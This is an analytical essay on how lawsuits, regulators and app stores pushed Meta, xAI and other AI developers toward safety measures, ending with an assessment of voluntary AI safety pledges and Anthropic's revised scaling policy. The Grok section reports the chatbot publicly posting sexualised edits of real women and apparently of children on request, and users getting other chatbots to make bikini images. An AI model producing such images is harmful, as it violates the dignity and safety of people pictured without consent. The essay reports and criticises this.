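Hiding the number of likes took even longer. Instagram tested this in 2019 to reduce teenagers' anxiety and improve the company's reputation, according to internal documents examined in *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). It made hidden likes optional in May 2021 but did not agree to make them the default for teenagers until the August 2026 settlement. Meta's leaders also turned down requests for staff and money. The New York Times (2024) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram,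 was among those who declined to fund one proposed safety project.

Much of this evidence comes from people suing Meta, who choose the most damaging documents. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses them of cherry-picking and points to measures it took despite the risk to growth, including private accounts and time limits set by parents. Both are real examples, but the delay over private accounts suggests that the risk to growth mattered a good deal to the company.

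### How strong the evidence of harm is

Social media exposes some teenagers to serious harm, whatever its average effect. In a 2021 Meta survey, about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. There is weaker evidence that ordinary use makes the average teenager depressed, and even weaker evidence that it caused the rise in teenage depression during the 2010s.

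Experiments generally find small effects. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by a similar amount. Neither study covers young teenagers, and the second concerns a version of Facebook without today's ranked video feeds.

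Surveys of teenagers find that heavier users tend to be somewhat unhappier. Orben and Przybylski (2019) calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. The psychologist Candace Odgers argues that part of the link may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Jonathan Haidt, another psychologist, replies that studies of individuals miss the largest effect. If all of a girl's friends socialise on Instagram, staying off it may make her lonelier, even if they would all be happier if none of them used it.

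Meta says the science supports it, citing a 2023 report by the US National Academies as showing that social media has no population-level effect on adolescent mental health. The report concluded only that existing research did not support the claim that social media causes such an effect, which leaves open the possibility that it does. Meta also notes that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with major depression fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This counts against the idea that social media is the main cause of teenage depression, but 2021 was a pandemic year and many other things changed too. Health Policy Watch's *Historic Meta Settlement Mandates Safer Social Media for Youth* mentions a European Commission panel of experts that linked excessive use to mental health crises among young people.

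If Instagram comforts most teenagers a little and badly harms a few, its average effect may be close to zero, but a precaution that protects those few could still be worth taking.

### Teen Accounts and the test of September 2025

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. They are private by default, limit who can send messages, restrict sensitive content and mute notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

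A year later, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and its partners published the results of an independent test of Meta's safety features in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, worked with the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy to set up accounts that posed as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers. They tried each feature in situations it was supposed to handle.

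The team tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed on its website and found that 30 (64%) were either ineffective or no longer available. Nine reduced harm but had significant limitations, and eight worked as advertised.

Meta replied that the testers had misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools worked. It said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It repeated these claims in January 2026, but without giving figures, so outsiders can't check them.

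The 64% figure calls for some caution because Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws and Meta's list was a set of press releases. The figure also counts a discontinued tool as a failure even if Meta replaced it with something better. But several of the tools that failed were central to Teen Accounts, including the controls on sensitive content and inappropriate contact. The number of features Meta launches is therefore a poor measure of safety, just as Responsible Care's list of practices was.

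### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

To get around Section 230, lawyers needed to sue over something other than users' posts. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM argued that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which she said had addicted her as a child. In March 2026 the jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

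The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm regardless of what the woman saw there. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too. The distinction between design and content can be challenged, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if it contains posts they want to see.

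The $6 million award equals about 16 minutes of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate. But more than 3,300 similar cases against Meta and other platforms are pending in California's state courts. If each ended with the same award, the companies together would owe about $20 billion.

New Mexico's attorney general relied on two other legal theories. The state first accused Meta of breaking consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Section 230 was less of an obstacle because the misleading statements were Meta's own. On 24 March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million.

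The state then argued before a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, that the platforms were a public nuisance, a claim governments have traditionally used against things like polluted waterways. In August he agreed and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. He compared the harm children suffered to pollution from a factory (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). In economic terms, he was describing an externality, borne here by families, schools and hospitals.

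Biedscheid also limited teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day, and required Meta to hide like counts. But he concluded that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to the ranking algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). His order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new safeguards. Meta said it would appeal both New Mexico decisions.

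### The settlement with the states

By 2024, attorneys general from 45 states and the District of Columbia had sued Meta, mostly through a coordinated effort that began in 2023. A federal trial for four of the states opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Béjar was the first witness, and Zuckerberg was due to testify. On 26 August, Meta settled with most states. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

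Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years, including about $1 billion to Texas. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.7 billion, or about 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue each year. The changes to its apps may cost it more. Meta will limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Both apps will also hide like counts from teenagers and let them choose a feed without personalised recommendations.

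The chronological feed shows an advantage of settling. Kentucky's attorney general pointed out that a court had refused after a trial to order one, but the states obtained it by negotiation, as Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026) reports. But a company can also refuse terms in a negotiation, and the agreement leaves infinite scroll in place. In Ortutay and Grantham-Philips's *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (2026), Béjar says the agreement lets Meta define harm. Florida declined to sign because it thought the terms were too weak.

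An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to staff, internal documents and raw data. Its recommendations are generally not binding, but Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness. The auditor can also take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). This resembles INPO's relationship with the NRC, which is also secretive, as the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

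The biggest weakness of the rules is that teenagers can switch to other apps. A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* used phone records from 1,803 young Android users to estimate how many teenagers the rules would reach. Facebook and Instagram accounted for only about a fifth of their social media time. A two-hour limit on those two apps would have affected 7.7% of them, compared with 63.1% if it had also covered Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?*. Two of the researchers have served as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits, though each company's share of screen time is not easy to skew.

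The settlement tries to deal with this by making about $5.3 billion of Meta's payment conditional on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments. If both do, Meta's own daily limit also falls to one hour per app. This gives the states a reason to pursue the two companies, but the companies have little reason to volunteer, because joining would cost them billions and staying out might win them Meta's teenage users. Neither had agreed by early December. Instagram is introducing the feed option and usage reminders that month and the stricter limits in 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect.

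### Rules in Australia, Britain and the European Union

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Companies, not children or parents, face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Meta began closing accounts a few days before the deadline, and the government reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in total. This figure is evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show how many teenagers came back with a false age or whether teenagers are better off.

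Britain and the EU have imposed broader duties on platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act requires them to assess risks to children and protect children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce risks to minors, including those from addictive design. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, nearly as much as the guaranteed part of its American settlement.

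### Which changes followed which pressure

Most of Meta's main changes for teenagers came shortly before or after an outside threat:

| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | A British privacy code for children was due to take effect in September | Private accounts pre-selected for new users under 16 |
| December 2021 | Haugen's disclosures, and a Senate hearing the next day | New time tools and plans for parental supervision |
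| September 2024 | State lawsuits and a House committee vote on a child safety bill | Teen Accounts |
| December 2025 | Australia's age limit | Closure of under-16s' accounts in Australia |
| August 2026 | Two jury verdicts and a federal trial | Time limits, night block and hidden likes |

Timing alone doesn't prove that pressure caused the changes. Large companies plan features months ahead, and Meta introduced others, including suicide prevention tools in 2017, without such an obvious threat. But differences between countries also suggest that pressure played a part. Meta has closed under-16s' accounts in Australia but not in the United States, and it says the settlement's new safeguards will apply only in the United States. Meta can evidently build these protections, so where it applies them seems to depend largely on the law. There are exceptions, such as the software that detects teenagers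 who claim to be adults, which Meta is extending worldwide, according to *Meta's AI Will Now Guess Your Age On Instagram* (Athrappully, 2026).

Meta continues to oppose regulation. In November 2026 it sued to block a California law that would stop platforms from offering autoplay and personalized recommendations to children under 16.

### When political pressure eased

Political pressure can also push a company to take fewer precautions. Meta began paying outside organisations to check facts on Facebook in December 2016, after criticism of false stories during that year's presidential election. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Meta also relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender, and stopped using automated systems to search for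 less serious violations.

Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been politically biased and Meta was removing too many harmless posts. He also described the recent elections as a cultural turning point. Trump, who had threatened him with prison, said the change was "probably" a response to those threats. Zuckerberg may have wanted it anyway, but he kept fact-checking outside the United States for the time being.

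Meta's own figures for the following months suggest a trade-off. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The figures don't show whether the extra posts did any harm offline.

Germany offers better evidence on that question. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied the law's effect on online hate and attacks on refugees by comparing places where many people used far-right social media with places where few did, before and after the law. If online hate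 contributes to violence, removing it should reduce attacks most where more people had been seeing it.

Posts became less hateful after the law, and those about refugees became less inflammatory. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% more in a town for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use, which is a small effect. The method can't detect any reduction that was equal everywhere, and it would give the wrong answer if attacks were falling faster in far-right areas for some other reason. The law did not change people's attitudes to refugees, and the economists attribute part of the fall in violence to attackers finding it harder to coordinate.

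A study of Germany's legal duty to remove hateful posts found that use of the moderated platforms rose, so the duty does not seem to have driven users away. Meta's managers, by contrast, had expected private accounts to drive teenagers away.

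## Grok's sexualised images and the role of the app stores

Meta took five years to make existing teenagers' accounts private. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted its chatbot Grok within about three weeks of users starting to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, on Musk's social network X. By then two countries had blocked Grok, and several others were investigating or threatening to. Apple privately threatened to remove the Grok app from its store the same month. The number of images fell sharply, but some users kept making them, and by early December 2026 neither Britain nor the EU had reached a decision in its investigation into X.

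### What Grok allowed, and on what scale

Users could reply to a woman's photo on X with a short request to change her clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly underneath. The first cases became known in May 2025, but the practice did not become widely popular until late December. Some users also asked Grok to add blood and bruises.

AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the people in the images looked 18 or younger. Another researcher found that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, 84 times as many as the top five deepfake websites.

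The best-known estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which classified a sample of Grok's images and scaled up the result. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of similar images on the forum 4chan, reports the group's estimate as 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The hourly count would give about 1.8 million over the same period, which is roughly consistent. But "sexualised" includes swimwear, and the group did not establish how many pictures showed real people who had not consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, which is a narrower legal category.

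xAI had spent little on preventing any of this. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using the product by the end of the year. The company was also marketing a "spicy" mode for its video generator. The people in the pictures bore most of the harm, and many of them had never used Grok.

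### What xAI changed, and when

| Date (2026) | Governments | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors | |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, asks X to explain by 9 January | |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister says all options are open, including a ban on X | Grok's account on X stops making images for non-subscribers |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
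| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X announces that Grok will no longer put real people in revealing clothing |
| 16–23 January | The Philippines blocks Grok, then lifts its block; Malaysia lifts its own | xAI promises the Philippines that it will remove certain tools; X adds safeguards in Malaysia |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access | |
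| By 19 March | | Grok's own website and app limit image generation to subscribers |

The restriction of 9 January did little because it applied only to Grok's public account. Non-subscribers could still make the images elsewhere on X and in the separate Grok app. Grok's refusals included a link to subscribe, so xAI was using a safety measure to sell subscriptions.

The restriction of 14 January also covered subscribers, but it relied partly on geo-blocking, which disables a feature based on the user's location. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear the next morning. CBS News reported on 26 January that X and Grok still let users undress people in photos.

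NBC News reported in April that the volume of sexualised images was well below January's, but its reporters had documented dozens of cases in the previous month. In June Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. It is hard to say how far the number fell, because cases that reporters happen to find can't be compared directly with an estimate of 3 million. The restrictions seem to have ended the craze without making the product safe.

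### Which pressure mattered

Both January restrictions came within days of government action. But governments, journalists and campaigners all acted in the same fortnight, so the dates alone can't show which of them persuaded xAI.

The blocks in South-East Asia are better evidence. The Philippines blocked Grok and restored access five days later, after xAI promised changes. Malaysia's block went much the same way. A company starts losing users on the first day of a block, whereas an investigation does it little harm until the regulator decides, which may be why xAI responded to these governments so quickly. The use of geo-blocking also suggests that local law mattered. Musk said at the time that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state.

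xAI's rivals were subject to the same laws, so their conduct helps to show how much of the problem was xAI's own doing. OpenAI's image generator, launched in 2025, screened both the user's request and the finished picture, with stricter checks for images of children. These safeguards were imperfect too. In December 2025 Wired reported that users had got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. But neither chatbot posted the results under the woman's own photo for everyone to see, and no flood of images on Grok's scale came to light. People suing xAI claim that it failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", as Vergnolle notes. xAI's own response is stronger evidence that safeguards were feasible, because the company introduced substantial restrictions within days once it had a reason to.

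### Investigations and new laws

The EU's Digital Services Act should have caught the problem earlier, because it requires large platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle found that none of the three reports X had published mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. X was assessing itself, much as chemical makers did under Responsible Care, although X had a legal duty to do it properly.

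The Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The EU has fined only two companies under the Act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, before the scandal. Vergnolle says the US administration is pressing Europe to scale back enforcement.

Ofcom has also moved slowly. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that it sent researchers to test X and Grok in February and March, but had not issued even provisional findings by its last update in October. Ofcom's staff did notice that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, and got X to fix this immediately. Ofcom then set that part of the case aside without a finding to concentrate on illegal content.

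In February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over images on the social network, but not xAI over the separate Grok app. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigations into both companies.

Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated the country's privacy law. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general demanded in January that xAI stop the images. Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. Section 230 protected Meta from claims over its users' posts, but it may offer less protection here because Grok made the pictures itself.

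The scandal also led to new law. In January the British government said it would urgently bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, and would ban nudification apps, which undress people in photos, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. The EU banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, with effect from 2 December 2026 and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, however, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, as UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports.

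### What Apple and Google did about Grok

App stores can act as private regulators because they have written rules, inspect products and can impose severe penalties. Apple reviews each app and each update before it appears in the App Store, which in most countries is the only practical way to put an app on an iPhone. Apple can reject an update, remove the app or close the developer's account. Google has similar powers over apps in its Play store, although Android users can install apps from elsewhere.

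In January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. They pointed out that both stores' rules already prohibited such content. They also said inaction would undermine the companies' claim, made in public and in court, that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). A campaign called Get Grok Gone sent the companies similar demands on 15 January.

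Neither company removed either app, and Apple said almost nothing in public. But Apple told the senators in a letter that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had asked the developers for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected a first update to Grok because the changes didn't go far enough. It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again, warning that it might remove the app. After more changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved the update. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* gives this account, based on a copy of the letter that NBC News obtained in April.

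Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* dates the letter to 30 January, so the exchange took less than a month. The letter is Apple's own account, and Apple had an interest in showing senators that it had acted. Still, the letter connects specific demands to specific product changes more directly than the dates of the government investigations do.

### Smaller "nudify" apps

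The stores have also struggled to keep out less famous apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found dozens of apps in the App Store that could undress people in photos. A second investigation in April found that the store's own search suggestions and advertisements were leading users to such apps. In July San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*.

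Apple tightened its rules on 16 October. Developers whose apps let people create or share material, including with AI, must now filter out non-consensual intimate images, provide a way to report them and cut off users who post them. Apple can also close the account of a developer who hides a feature from its reviewers, according to TuttoTech's *Apple cambia le regole dell’App Store* (2026). Apple says its rules had long prohibited nudification apps, which suggests the main problem was enforcement. Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules to stop AI apps* notes that developers can still disguise a feature or add it after approval.

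About two weeks later, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps, still available from the two stores, that people could use to make deepfakes. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project that Apple and Google have made a combined $3.9 billion from nudify apps. Sherman campaigns against the stores. The figure also apparently counts Grok as a nudify app, so much of the money may have come from people using Grok for other things. But the stores do take a commission on sales, and they don't bear the harm to the people pictured.

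### Should governments rely on gatekeepers?

The main argument for app store enforcement is speed. Apple obtained changes to both apps within a month, while Ofcom had no provisional findings after nine months. Apple could also act against the Grok app, which was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, and its decisions can affect iPhone users in many countries at once.

App stores don't control what people can reach through a web browser. Removing Grok from both stores would have left its website running, and the undressing sites that were still open in December don't need an app store. Either Apple's standard was fairly low or its checks were weak, since NBC News was still finding new sexualised images more than two months after Apple approved the app.

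People outside couldn't question that approval at the time because they didn't know about it. Ofcom has to publish its reasons and hear X's side before it reaches a decision. Apple didn't have to explain anything to the people in the pictures, and a developer removed from its store may have little chance of a fair hearing.

Enforcement also seems to depend on who requests it and who would be punished. The senators contrasted the companies' inaction over Grok with their quick removal of apps for lawfully reporting immigration enforcement, which followed pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a long-standing suspicion that the stores are more lenient with rich companies that have many users. Apple's private negotiation with xAI fits that suspicion, but so many small nudify apps have stayed in the stores that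 poor inspection seems to be a problem too.

Apple may have feared retaliation as well. X and xAI were already suing it on antitrust grounds, and removing their apps would have given them another grievance. When Britain considered banning X, a Republican member of Congress called for sanctions against the country. There is no direct evidence that such fears affected Apple's decision, but a company has more reason than a regulator to avoid a fight over harm that falls on other people.

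Governments can reduce some of these problems by supervising the app stores. In November US lawmakers warned Apple and other companies to crack down on nudify apps or face action by Congress, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026). On 2 December, the day the EU's ban took effect, the European Commission formally asked Apple and Google how their stores assess the risk from nudify apps and what they do to stop people, including children, from downloading them.

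## AI developers' safety pledges, from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

Eight months after the Grok scandal, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, joined five other technology executives at the White House in promising to control and audit their most advanced AI models. Many of the same companies had already made safety pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024. Those pledges led them to publish more about how they test their models, but outsiders could check only part of what the companies had promised. Anthropic dropped its best-known promise in 2026, saying it made little sense to be the only company keeping it. The 2026 accord adds outside audits but does not commit the companies to publishing the results.

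### The eight White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits companies to:

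- test new models by red-teaming, in which the company's staff and outside experts try to make a system do something dangerous
- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
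- publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them
- research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Only the promise to publish reports was certain to give outsiders something to check. Several other promises were too vague to break. For instance, companies committed to "protecting children" without saying from what or how.

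The promises about particular models were also narrow at first. They applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all others already released, so a company well behind the leaders could release new models that these promises didn't cover. The September version instead set the threshold at each company's own best existing model.

The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, agreed in the institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

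### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, drawn from the White House's own wording of the eight commitments. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

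Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence, so leaks and press reports did not count. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the combinations, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreement rate is fairly high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on the commitments' vague wording.

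The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages differed widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated material | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% |
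| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 100% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 67% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for the security of model weights, and Amazon and Google each met one. The other 11 companies met none.

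Some of the points were easy to earn. Half the companies got full marks for labelling because they made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label. Without those points, the overall average would be about 49%. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

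Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. A company with a high score has therefore published evidence of many such steps, but it may still be doing harm.

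A low score is also hard to interpret. Apart from the public reports, the companies had not promised to publish how they were keeping their commitments. A company could have excellent security and score zero because it kept the details secret, perhaps for fear of helping thieves. Some of the 11 companies at zero also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence that companies were careless with their weights, but it does show that the public had little way to tell, more than a year after most of them signed. The researchers point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

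The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Several of the six had safety teams before 2023 and might have done much of the work they were scored on without the pledge.

The researchers recommended that future pledges specify what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role in the industry and include public reports on progress. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken.

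### The Seoul commitments and frontier safety policies

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a more specific set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The 16 original signatories included xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China, none of which had signed the White House commitments. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

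Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Such a policy sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, such as a level of help with building a biological weapon. It then tests how close each model is to a threshold and explains which safeguards will keep the risk below it. If no safeguard can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

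Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it, because each company chooses its own thresholds and usually runs the tests itself. Signatories can withhold commercially sensitive information, and they can change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

There was already some reason to doubt the developers' pledges. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

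Companies did better at keeping the promise to publish policies. Wildeford, writing from Paris in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, observed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all issued or updated one by the time of the summit there. Anthropic already had a policy from 2023, so at least half of the original 16 had published one.

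Meta followed Anthropic 17 months later, in the same month as the deadline it had agreed with two governments. The deadline probably explains the timing better than a race to the top prompted by Anthropic's example. But governments might not have asked for such policies if Anthropic and a few others had not already written them.

### How Anthropic rewrote its own promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

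Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that promise. Under the policy, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, with rules for having outsiders review them. It also separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what the company will do by itself.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company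 could slow down alone without help from regulators.

This is the logic of a race to the bottom, but Anthropic's added claim about everyone else's safety is more doubtful. A pause by one careful company could make the world less safe if it gave a careless rival the lead, or safer if the rival had been racing mainly to catch up. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than restraint by all, which gives Anthropic some support, but one lab's restraint still has some value. A company that pauses training can also keep studying its existing models for as long as it can pay for the work.

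Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, says the company was always free to revise the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that earlier versions specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

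In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi (thezvi, the blogger whose criticism of the race to the top came up earlier) objects that people relied on that impression. He thinks Anthropic broke important promises, and that this will make it harder for AI companies to trust one another and for governments to trust them. He credits the company with announcing the change openly and in advance. He also notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the original policy led to modestly stronger safeguards at Anthropic and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write policies of their own.

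Karnofsky is right that the warning was public, so "revised" may be fairer than "broke". But a promise that lapses when rivals don't match it can't restrain a company in a race, which is when restraint matters most. Such a promise is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which contain no exception for reckless competitors. Anthropic was criticized for the change and perhaps lost some trust, but no regulator could fine it and no customer could sue it solely for breaching the policy.

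Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and by 8 July the company had reached Version 3.4. Such frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one version, though it isn't necessarily bad, since the models change quickly too.

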